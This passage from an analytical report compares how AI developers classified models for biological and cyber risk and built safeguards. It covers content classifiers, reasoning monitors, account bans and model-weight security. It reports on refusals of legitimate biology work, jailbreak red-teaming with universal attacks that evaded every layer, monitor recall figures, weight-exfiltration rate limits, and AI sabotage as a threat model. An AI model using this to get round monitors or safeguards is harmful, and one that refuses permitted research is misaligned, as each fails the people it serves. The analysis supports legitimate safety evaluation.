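The biology version did well on written questions about biological threats but was worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, which OpenAI had judged below High in April. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other internal biology tests. On SecureBio's four question sets, it performed about as well as o3 on average. SecureBio also ran a wider assessment, which included red-teaming, and judged it below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

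The cybersecurity version improved very little. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals did not help, and browsing seldom did. Neither this version nor o3 could complete any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level hacking challenges. That many attempts may be feasible for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

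OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

### A comparison that moved during the test

OpenAI compared a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned model was generally the strongest in biology, but most of its leads were small or within the margin of error. It had a clear lead on TroubleshootingBench, which was built from scientists' own laboratory procedures. On SecureBio's question sets, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. They did not give the rival models equivalent training, so the comparison probably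 understated what attackers could already get from them.

At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the assessment, and OpenAI cites them as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. Other companies' models thus strengthened the case for release without any change in gpt-oss itself.

A developer that relies only on such comparisons can justify each release by pointing to the last model someone else published. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical capability in this way without any clear jump. OpenAI had used much the same argument in July to justify treating ChatGPT agent as High. For gpt-oss, it also tested the model against its own threshold, so it did not rely on the comparison alone. The warning will matter more as open models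 approach that threshold.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the research non-profit METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the fine-tuning method. They received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked highly urgent.

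Besides changes to the wording, the review led OpenAI to add training data on faulty protocols, update the virology test and introduce a protocol test whose answers models could not find online. OpenAI declined to repeat all the evaluations by generating several attempts and keeping the best, because it expected little further gain. The reviewers advised on the method, and the Safety Advisory Group decided what the results meant.

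OpenAI also rejected a recommendation to drop the older protocol test from its thresholds. Reviewers objected that the test covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI replied that it provided "a unique safety signal" and kept it as a required part of the assessment. A low score on this test helped to clear gpt-oss, since fixing protocols was the skill on which the fine-tuned model most clearly fell short. But ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking also scored below the median expert on the test, and OpenAI still treated both as High.

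### Two models close to o3

On SecureBio's question sets, both gpt-5-thinking and the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking and gpt-oss within two days of each other, but it applied its High safeguards to gpt-5-thinking and let anyone download gpt-oss.

This is defensible because the gpt-oss result already included an estimate of what a well-funded attacker could add, whereas gpt-5-thinking might improve further with better tools or training. OpenAI had also classified gpt-5-thinking as High mainly to prepare for future updates, and publishing gpt-oss did not commit the company to publishing a stronger successor.

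The defence depends on how close OpenAI came to the real upper limit, and Wallace and colleagues give reasons for doubt. Their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and most of the tests substituted harmless tasks for dangerous ones. More training on scientific text might also restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. Filtering is one of the few protections that stay with published weights, but its effect was hard to detect. OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biological datasets, yet gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

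Developers can correct a mistake about a hosted model after release but not one about published weights, which is an argument for a wider margin below the danger threshold when the weights will be public. Because the gpt-oss weights would be public, OpenAI tested the model more aggressively. This reduced one source of uncertainty, but OpenAI did not specify any extra distance that an open model must keep from the High threshold. It said it based its decision on the measured distance. Releasing the weights also meant that a precautionary High classification would have had far greater drawbacks than it did for gpt-5-thinking.

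### The faster GPT-5 models

In GPT-5, a fast model called gpt-5-main answers most questions, and a router sends harder ones to gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI applied its biological safeguards to gpt-5-thinking, including the version that runs several lines of thought in parallel, and to the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI did not list gpt-5-main among the models covered.

OpenAI does not explain the omission in its account of the classification. The most likely reason is that the models have different predecessors. OpenAI presents gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, which it had described as close to High, and gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning. This is a sensible first step in dividing the models, but a model's place in a product range is weaker evidence than a test. For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini did noticeably better than the larger gpt-5-thinking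 on simulated network attacks.

The distinction also became less clear over time. GPT-5.1 Instant, the next fast model, could decide when to think before responding, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). OpenAI continued to treat GPT-5.1 as High in biology, but its later statements imply that this excluded the Instant model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) has results on disallowed content, mental health and medical questions, but none on dangerous capabilities, and it refers readers to the GPT-5.2 card for safety measures.

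### GPT-5.5 Instant: the first fast model treated as High

Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), dated 4 May, described the model as the first in the Instant line that the company treated as High, in both biology and cybersecurity.

The reason is clearest in cybersecurity. OpenAI tested the model at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, although the released product uses a low one. It closely matched GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI already treated as High, completing 10 of 13 simulated attacks, compared with 9 for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 12 for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI therefore based the classification on what the model could do with more computation.

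OpenAI gave no similar explanation for biology, where the results were mixed:

| Test | Expert comparison | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Median expert, 22.1% | Above |
| Open-ended protocol questions | Expert consensus, 54% | Below |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Expert consensus, 80% | Just above if every refusal or partial safe answer counts as correct, otherwise below |
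| TroubleshootingBench | 80th-percentile expert, 36.4% | Below, and lower than the comparison models |

Both GPT-5.5 Instant and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below the indicative threshold on TroubleshootingBench, but OpenAI treated only GPT-5.5 Instant as High. OpenAI could place GPT-5.5 Instant, but not gpt-oss, behind monitors it already used for other models.

On a set of deliberately difficult artificial prompts about biology, GPT-5.5 Instant's training alone prevented a prohibited answer 48.1 per cent of the time, compared with 81.3 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Adding the automated monitors raised the figure for GPT-5.5 Instant to 92.3 per cent. On prompts drawn from real use, its training alone succeeded 98.9 per cent of the time. Still, the difficult prompts showed that the less capable model was much easier to push into a prohibited answer. If OpenAI had left it outside the High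 safeguards because it was less capable, it would have removed the monitors from the model that depended on them more.

### Claude Haiku 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model, in October 2025 under the ASL-2 Standard. The company explained that its tests had found only limited risks of the model helping to produce CBRN weapons.

As written, the policy did not allow exemptions based on a model's size or speed, so the decision depended on the model's measured distance from the danger threshold, as it had for Sonnet 4.

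By October, Anthropic had been running the ASL-3 protections for five months and could presumably have extended them to Haiku 4.5. It decided instead that the model did not need them, which is some evidence that the company's margin, and not just the availability of safeguards, determines which models get them. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.5 Instant suggests the opposite, at least in biology, where the company extended its safeguards to a model with mixed results.

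### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025. It had no rule comparable to Google's alert threshold, nor did it make a precautionary classification like those of Anthropic and OpenAI. In a model card published in August, xAI reported that Grok 4 had strong biological knowledge and described filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. Grok 4 thus had some of the same kinds of protection as the models treated as High, but no published threshold linked them to its test results.

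SecureBio's tests allow a rough comparison, because OpenAI included Grok 4's scores in its report on GPT-5. The scores are averages over ten runs.

| SecureBio test | Grok 4 | Difference from gpt-5-thinking | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, text only | 45.8% | −0.2 points | – |
| Human pathogens | 51.4% | −2.3 points | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 51.7% | +3.7 points | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 37.4% | −10.2 points | – |

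Grok 4 scored clearly below gpt-5-thinking on World-Class Biology, but close to it or higher on the other three tests. These scores would not have settled its classification at OpenAI, which had judged o3 to be below High despite similar results. Under Anthropic's rule, however, xAI would have needed strong evidence that Grok 4 lacked the dangerous ability, and scoring well above human experts is not such evidence.

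xAI's policy did not force that question before release. Users had access to Grok 4 for weeks before the company published its own account of the model's biological knowledge and the filters meant to contain it.

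## Filters, monitoring and account bans

Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike xAI, described their biological safeguards when they released their models. Neither company relied on a claim that its model lacked the dangerous ability, so the case for release depended on the safeguards.

Anthropic and OpenAI planned for much the same attacker. Anthropic expects a non-expert trying to build a weapon to need "substantial and persistent guidance", with dozens of queries over weeks or months. OpenAI also expects misuse to take weeks or months. The models already refuse such requests, so the attacker needs a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the refusals. A jailbreak that works on one question is little use for a long project, so the companies concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many requests. Anthropic worries most about those that also leave the model's abilities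 intact, because a novice can't correct vague or wrong answers.

### A request to Claude Opus 4

An input classifier first checks the user's message. If the message passes, Opus 4 responds, though its training may lead it to refuse. An output classifier reads the answer as Opus 4 writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that this classifier estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate rises above a set level, the system stops the answer.

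Both classifiers are language models that Anthropic fine-tuned for the task. The company began with a "constitution", which lists prohibited uses, clearly permitted uses, and uses that are relevant to the threat but could be legitimate. It then generated synthetic requests and answers for each category and trained the classifiers on them. If the threat changes, Anthropic can revise the list and generate new examples without waiting for real cases of misuse.

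At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic was considering a wider scope. The company did not aim to block single, widely available facts, such as the formula of a nerve agent, but the safeguards often block them anyway.

Slower measures back up the real-time classifiers. Offline classifiers examine conversations afterwards, within limits set by privacy and data retention. They can be more powerful because no user is waiting, but they run too late to block an answer. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and pays researchers between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. It opened this bug bounty with the security company HackerOne before launch. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited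 researchers to attack classifiers that Anthropic had not yet deployed.

When someone reports a jailbreak, Anthropic has a language model write many variations on it and trains a new classifier on them. The company tested this on about 16,000 red-team prompts, split into an earlier and a later half. Training on variations of the earlier attacks cut the success rate of the later ones from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it can take days. A weakness that requires a new kind of defence could take weeks or months to fix.

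Customers can apply for an exemption if the classifiers would block their legitimate work. Anthropic checks each organisation's legitimacy, security and record of following the usage policy. It continues to monitor exempt users and can turn the classifiers back on.

### A request to ChatGPT agent

OpenAI sorted biological content into three categories. "Dual use" means that the same knowledge can serve legitimate research or a weapon.

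| Category | What it covers | Ordinary users | Planned trusted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponisation | Help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use | Refusal | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Help that meaningfully advances the design, modification, growth or use of a self-replicating agent | General answers only | Detailed answers |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations and concepts | Usually answered | Answered |

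OpenAI trained the agent to follow these rules, then added two tiers of automated checks. A fast topic classifier checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower monitor, itself a reasoning model, assigns the response to a category and determines whether the user may see it. The checks cover all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, calls to outside tools and the final answer.

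OpenAI also looks for users who are trying to create a biological threat. Automated systems and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, examine suspicious accounts. The company can ban users, tries to stop them from returning under other accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases. A separate team fixes jailbreaks found through a bug bounty, on social media or in the company's own traffic.

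OpenAI reused this system for gpt-5-thinking but had to adapt it for the API, through which other companies build products on the model. OpenAI may be unable to tell whether a harmful API request comes from the developer or from one of the developer's customers. It therefore introduced a field in which developers can label each end user, so that it can ban one person without cutting off a whole product. Developers who refuse to use the field after repeated harmful requests may lose access.

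The trusted-access programme was still a plan in July, and OpenAI was still building it in August under the name Life Science Research Special Access Program.

### How OpenAI's layers combine

OpenAI first measured how often training alone produced a safe response, which could be a refusal or an answer too general to be dangerous.

| Prompts | o4-mini | ChatGPT agent | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
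| Hard prompts from red-teamers with relevant doctorates | 0.779 | 0.879 | 0.829 | 0.921 |
| Risky prompts resembling real traffic | 0.905 | 0.969 | 0.899 | 0.957 |

OpenAI reports recall and precision for its automated checks. Recall is the share of relevant content that a filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged content that is relevant. The topic classifier had a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737. The reasoning monitor had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647 on a deliberately difficult set of examples.

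Suppose an attacker sends ChatGPT agent 1,000 prompts as hard as those in the first row. Training alone gives 879 safe responses and leaves 121 unsafe ones. The topic classifier recognises about 116 of these as biology and misses 5. The monitor catches about 97 of the 116 and misses 19. In total, about 24 unsafe answers reach the user:

1,000 × (1 − 0.879) × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 24.

With the same two tiers around it, o4-mini would have let through about 43 and gpt-5-thinking about 15.

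This is an illustration, not an estimate of real performance, because the three figures come from different test sets and multiplying them assumes that the layers fail independently. The monitor's test set included jailbreaks that had defeated an earlier version, so the monitor would probably do better on ordinary harmful answers. But a prompt that defeats the model's training may also be more likely to defeat the monitor. In the extreme case of a true universal jailbreak, the same strategy gets through nearly every time, so the average of 24 in 1,000 no longer applies.

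The example also shows why account bans matter. At that rate, an attacker who needed 30 harmful answers would have to make about 1,270 attempts, and the monitor would block about 120 answers. Each block is a warning that reviewers can act on. A filter that misses some harmful answers can still be part of a strong barrier if the company acts before the attacker has learned enough and recognises the same person under a new account.

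### What the filters cost biologists

The topic classifier has a precision of 0.737, so about 26 of every 100 items it flags as biology are about something else. This hardly affects users, since those items only go on to the second check.

The monitor's precision on the difficult test set was 0.647, meaning that about 35 of every 100 items it flagged as dangerous were not dangerous, according to the biology experts who labelled them. OpenAI deliberately accepted blocking some safe uses in order to catch more dangerous content.

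Precision describes only the flagged answers, so the 35 per cent figure is not the share of answers that biologists lose. Precision also changes with how common dangerous content is. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 biology answers are dangerous, and that the monitor catches 84 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It then flags 1,083 answers, of which 92 per cent are harmless, but a legitimate biologist loses only one answer in a hundred. The 1 per cent is an invented figure, since OpenAI did not report how often the monitor flags harmless answers in real traffic.

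Precision also doesn't measure how much legitimate research the monitor blocks, which may be the larger problem. OpenAI's high-risk category includes detailed help with modifying or growing a virus even when the purpose is a vaccine or a therapy, so blocking a vaccine researcher's request for such help counts as correct. Trusted access was meant to help these scientists, but OpenAI switched on the filters before the programme was ready.

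Anthropic's classifiers may impose a similar burden. Anthropic reports that they blocked either the question or the model's answer for 72.3 per cent of the questions in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, although the test leaves out some clearly hazardous information. Anthropic presents the figure as evidence of broad coverage, but it also suggests that a virologist with a failed experiment would get no answer to many practical questions. In the retraining experiment, false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent, so repairs can make the problem worse. Anthropic believes that adding harmless examples to the training data would probably limit this effect.

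Later Claude models differ widely in how often they refuse to assess harmless biological sequences. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6 per cent of harmless sequences and 82.8 per cent of toxins, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6 per cent of harmless sequences and 76.4 per cent of toxins. Only the difference on harmless sequences is too large to be chance, so Sonnet 5's extra caution blocked far more legitimate work without a clear gain in safety. The refusals may have come from the models or from filters around them.

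### Attempts to break OpenAI's safeguards

Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI asked 16 experienced red-teamers with biosafety-relevant doctorates to try to defeat its safeguards. They considered 110 of their 179 submissions unsafe. The other 69 seemed safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the agent had been too cautious. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. The company either patched each one or decided after review that its policy allowed the content. It did not publish how many fell into each group, so the number that led to a fix is not public.

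Outside organisations also tested the two models. FAR.AI is a research non-profit, and Gray Swan runs a public platform for red-teaming.

| Tester | Model | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | ChatGPT agent | 40 hours | Three partial vulnerabilities; more resilient than other models it had tested comparably |
| UK AI Security Institute | ChatGPT agent, starting with o3 and earlier safeguards | Four rounds | Seven universal attacks, all patched |
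| FAR.AI | gpt-5-thinking | 80 hours | No attack evaded every layer and kept high-quality output |
| 19 contractors with biology doctorates | gpt-5-thinking | About 380 hours | 46 reports, 3 with practically useful content, which the monitor would have blocked |
| Gray Swan participants | gpt-5-thinking | 28,367 attempts | 277 successful reports; the monitor would have blocked 58 of 60 that OpenAI reviewed |
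| UK AI Security Institute | gpt-5-thinking | Not reported | Several ways past the model's refusals; one attack evaded every layer |

The UK institute's results are the most informative, because it had help that no ordinary attacker gets, including OpenAI's policy text and the monitors' reasoning. It found universal attacks in July and another in August, which OpenAI was still patching when its GPT-5 report came out. OpenAI argues that anyone developing the August attack in practice would have triggered many flags and eventually been banned. That may well be true, but the argument relies on account enforcement as the last line of defence. FAR.AI had given a related warning in July that the heavy reliance on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use could be a single point of failure.

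OpenAI tested enforcement by sending two days of red-team traffic through its normal review process. The process queued every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This shows that the process can find people who send many harmful requests in a short time, but someone who spread the same requests over months might be harder to spot. OpenAI did not report how long the reviews took or how many innocent users the process would have queued.

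In another exercise, people with no background in biology took two one-hour quizzes on making biological agents. They could use the web for one quiz, and both the web and ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on for the other.

| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin, a plant toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3% | 50.5% ± 7.9% |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4% | 36.9% ± 9.7% |

The figures after the ± sign are 95 per cent confidence intervals. OpenAI designed the exercise to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations, and found none. If the groups are treated as independent, the agent's benefit on the abrin quiz was 5.8 ± 9 points. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one of 10 points is still plausible. OpenAI also cites this exercise as evidence that users could not gradually assemble dangerous knowledge from many acceptable answers. A one-hour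 quiz is weak evidence for that, because the company's threat model involves weeks or months of persistent use.

### The evidence for Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic ran its largest tests on earlier classifiers, and some of those tests covered a different danger. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked participants to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight, taking an estimated 50 hours on average and at least 33 hours each. The classifiers on Opus 4 covered biology, were smaller, and had a lower target for false positives. Anthropic acknowledges that these classifiers might be less robust.

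The release candidate was tested mainly with automated attacks. The classifiers blocked 99.7 per cent of about 10,000 prompts that combined known jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3 per cent of a set of successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1 per cent for a previous system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. These are strong results against known methods, but they don't show how well the classifiers would block new ones.

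Anthropic also studied whether a successful jailbreak would help a novice. The 24 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology. Anthropic divided them into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, another had a helpful-only model, and the third had a protected model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The third group did no better than the first, even though Anthropic gave it an extra day because of technical problems. The helpful-only group did significantly better than both.

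The jailbreak therefore seems to have removed much of the model's usefulness. But the study had only eight people in each group and tested one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks have the same effect. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later found that two other attacks reduced Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent and 49 per cent. Attackers can presumably look for methods that impair the model less.

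### Refusals and computing costs

Sharma and colleagues found that the original classifiers raised refusals on Anthropic's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

Sharma and colleagues measured these figures on an improved system, which refused more than 95 per cent of automated attacks, compared with 14 per cent for the unprotected model. The best-known safety result came from an earlier prototype, which 405 invited participants attacked for an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. That prototype refused far more legitimate requests than later versions.

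Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, compared four designs. "High-risk vulnerabilities" are attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
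| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The production version saves computation mainly by using a simple probe that reads signals already present inside the model as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a full classifier, similar to OpenAI's two-tier system. According to *Exstill* (2026), Anthropic estimates the extra computation at roughly 1 per cent on Opus 4 traffic. That fits the table, since 3.5 per cent of the original 23.7 per cent is about 0.8 per cent.

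Most of the fall in refusals came before the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the original 0.38, but they report 0.073 for the previous generation. An average over all traffic can also hide a much higher rate for one group. A rate of 0.05 per cent means 500 refusals in a million requests. If all 500 fell on 10,000 biology questions, 5 per cent of those questions would be refused.

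The gain in robustness is also uncertain. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the production version over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found about 3.7. If attempts are independent, there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none at that rate. The drop in cost is much better established. Classifiers are now cheaper to run than they were in May 2025, so Anthropic can use them on more models.

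### From "the model cannot" to "the safeguards hold"

Anthropic and OpenAI argued that their models might be able to give an attacker enough help to be dangerous, but that safeguards would keep attackers from getting it. A developer that clears a model on its test results argues instead that the model cannot give that much help. If that is true, it stays true wherever the model runs, at least until someone improves the model. Safeguards have to work every day, on every product, against people trying to defeat them, and they give no protection if someone steals the weights.

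OpenAI makes the stronger claim that, with its safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes in its threat model. It also accepts that someone may discover a universal jailbreak after release, in which case its argument depends on detecting and stopping the misuse in time. The attacks that the UK institute found make detection and response essential, but the published evidence for them is much thinner than the evidence on filters.

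Anthropic interprets its standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm, and it expects some jailbreaks to succeed. It predicts that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks will be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". The upper end of that range is 73 days a year, which would allow 14 jailbreaks if each took five days to fix. Anthropic does not derive its prediction from data.

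Whether this is acceptable depends on how attackers would use the model. In a 60-day project, an attacker might have a working jailbreak for 6 to 12 days. An attacker who needs advice after every failed experiment would often be stuck, but one day is enough for someone who can get a complete plan in one sitting. Anthropic considers the need for repeated advice much more likely and leaves short interactions out of its main analysis, though it believes the classifiers reduce the risk from those too. If it is wrong, quick repairs would protect much less than its argument suggests.

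The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which welcomed OpenAI's classification of the agent, also praised the safeguards. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran calls them a model for other developers, compares the three content categories to a traffic light, and commends the outside testing and the plan for continuous monitoring. She leaves open how well the system will resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI will vet researchers for trusted access, and how quickly it can detect and stop a malicious user. She considers the last question perhaps the most critical, and OpenAI's two-day enforcement exercise does not settle it.

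Another objection is that each company judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's full Safeguards Report is internal, and the company's own advisory group found the measures sufficient. Anthropic published a redacted report and discusses stricter readings of its standard, including one that would require protection against every path to harm, but rejects them as disproportionate. That is reasonable, since no filter is perfect, but it means Anthropic decided both how strong the safeguards had to be and whether they were strong enough.

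## Securing model weights and the time preparation took

Filters and account bans can't stop someone who steals the model weights and runs them elsewhere, so Anthropic's ASL-3 Standard and OpenAI's High classification also call for securing the weights.

A developer can build its filters separately and switch them on at release, but it has to secure the weights earlier, because they exist months before release and staff have to use them. Anthropic tested snapshots of Opus 4 saved during training, so there were already weights worth stealing by the time a test gave a warning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allows about a month for full testing and a decision, and a model could spend that month under the older, weaker security. A developer can repair a filter after a jailbreak, but it cannot undo the theft of weights.

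The work of securing model weights is also broader, because closing one route of attack does little if an attacker can use another. Anthropic considered six routes: employees' devices, software suppliers, offices and the people in them, cloud servers, limited access that an attacker expands, and removal of the data.

### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3 to defend against hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, some insiders, and state-sponsored groups that attack widely without singling out a target. The standard does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten other groups with state-level resources that can devise new kinds of attack. Anthropic reasoned that a model at CBRN-3 would not meaningfully increase the harm such attackers could do. That makes sense for a state with its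 own weapons experts, though a state might steal the model for commercial or military reasons and then fail to keep it secret.

Two of the main controls follow established practice at other security-conscious organisations. Under two-party authorisation, an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, so a hacker who takes over one account can't immediately get the weights. Access expires automatically. Software allowlists let company computers run only approved programs, which blocks less sophisticated malware.

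Anthropic describes another control, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, as more experimental. It exploits the size of the files:

copying time = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate.

If the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, a thief could copy them in 2.2 hours at a gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second the copy would take about 9 days, and at 1 megabit per second about 93 days, which would give security staff much longer to notice. A thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, could cut the 9 days to a little over 2.

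These figures are illustrative, since Anthropic published neither the size of its models nor its limits. In May 2025, Anthropic called the limits preliminary and expected to reach rates low enough to make undetected theft very difficult "over time". It also said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

Other details suggest that Anthropic only narrowly met the standard. Under the policy, roughly 5 to 10 per cent of employees are expected to work on security or related tasks, and Anthropic reported 5.2 per cent. In May 2024 it had put the share at about 8 per cent and expected it to grow. The company was growing, so the number of security staff may still have risen. Anthropic was still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design and suggested important improvements, but Anthropic published no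 audit of how well the finished controls worked.

### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

OpenAI said much less, giving security a single paragraph in its report on ChatGPT agent. That paragraph lists access control, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, monitoring, and internal teams that look for intrusions and insider threats. Elsewhere, the report mentions additional controls to keep the helpful-only version from being stolen. That version would be especially valuable to a thief because OpenAI has removed its refusals. OpenAI did not say which attackers it expected to stop or give any figures.

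AI Lab Watch, a blog that checks AI companies' safety claims, objected that OpenAI never stated outright whether it had met its own security standard for High capability. OpenAI wrote that it was activating the "associated safeguards" for that level. Under its framework these should include security, but readers have to infer that they did. The blog also considered the standard too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim of compliance. It thought OpenAI probably believed it was in compliance.

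Companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, since those details would help attackers. But a company can say which attackers it means to stop without revealing how, as Anthropic did.

Google's framework uses the security levels that RAND, a research organisation, defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The five levels range from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. For its first critical levels in biology and cybersecurity, Google recommends controls at about RAND's second level, which covers professional hackers looking for easy opportunities. RAND's third level adds criminal syndicates and insiders, and is closer to Anthropic's list of attackers. Google recommends higher levels only for models that could accelerate or automate AI research.

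On paper, Google's recommendation for a model that could help cause mass casualties resembles Anthropic's ordinary ASL-2 security, which should stop "most opportunistic attackers". Google's actual security may be much stronger, since it was a very large technology company with its own security teams long before it built Gemini. The modest recommendation helps explain why Google could report, when it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, that the model's weights already had the recommended protection, while Anthropic had to strengthen its security to meet its own standard.

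### Which insiders count

Anthropic's commitments were more specific, so critics could check them. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced the ASL-3 protections, the company replaced version 2.1 of its policy with version 2.2. The changelog lists one change, to a footnote about insiders.

| | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Insider risk that Anthropic undertakes to mitigate | "Most insider risk" | "Basic insider risk" |
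| Insiders outside the standard | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "Sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Definition of a sophisticated insider | None | Anyone with continuing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access |

In Anthropic's earlier wording, the exception applied to something like a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new definition of "sophisticated" depends only on access. An engineer who works with the weights every day and decides on impulse to copy them would count as a sophisticated insider, even without special skill or foreign backing. Anthropic calls the change "a minor revision" on its web page about the policy.

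The day after the ASL-3 announcement, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its requirements for defending against insiders with access to certain systems (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025). He argued that the change might be large, because Anthropic had not disclosed how many employees had this access or which systems counted. Criminal hackers often break in by taking over an insider's account, so a company that doesn't defend against these insiders may also be exposed to criminals, whom the standard does cover.

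He also suspected that the finished controls did not meet the old wording. If Anthropic had decided before 14 May that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, it might have breached its own policy for a time. He acknowledged that the explanation could be innocent, such as temporary measures that satisfied the old wording or a decision on Opus 4 that came after the edit. He did not think the immediate danger was great, and he thought most other companies had worse policies, but he worried that outsiders could not tell which explanation was true.

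In the changelog, Anthropic argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to bring this about. Few employees could steal the weights, so excluding them from the scope of the ASL-3 Security Standard would not change the risk much. The standard also applies to models that can automate the work of a junior AI researcher. For those models, Anthropic argued that the main danger is AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which generally doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

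The argument about CBRN-3 is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic wrote eight days later. In its report on the new protections, Anthropic warned that stolen weights would give an attacker the "persistent and unfettered access" central to its threat model. A single thief could also publish the weights, giving many people a model without safeguards at once. If theft mattered little at CBRN-3, that would count against most of the ASL-3 Security Standard, not just the part about insiders.

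Anthropic's actual controls are a better defence of the edit than its argument. Two-party authorisation applies to the employees whom the new wording excludes, so a hacker who took over one of their accounts would still need a second person's approval. Anthropic also said it would keep improving its protections against more sophisticated insiders. The edit clearly reduced what Anthropic promised, but it may not have weakened the company's actual protections. However, Anthropic's reasoning does not explain why the change came just before the release, because none of it depends on anything the company learned in May.

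Anthropic also did not specify whether, under the new definition, employees of companies that host Claude on their own servers count as "sophisticated" if they have access to the machines that run the model. It requires these companies to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders.

### The promise to define ASL-4

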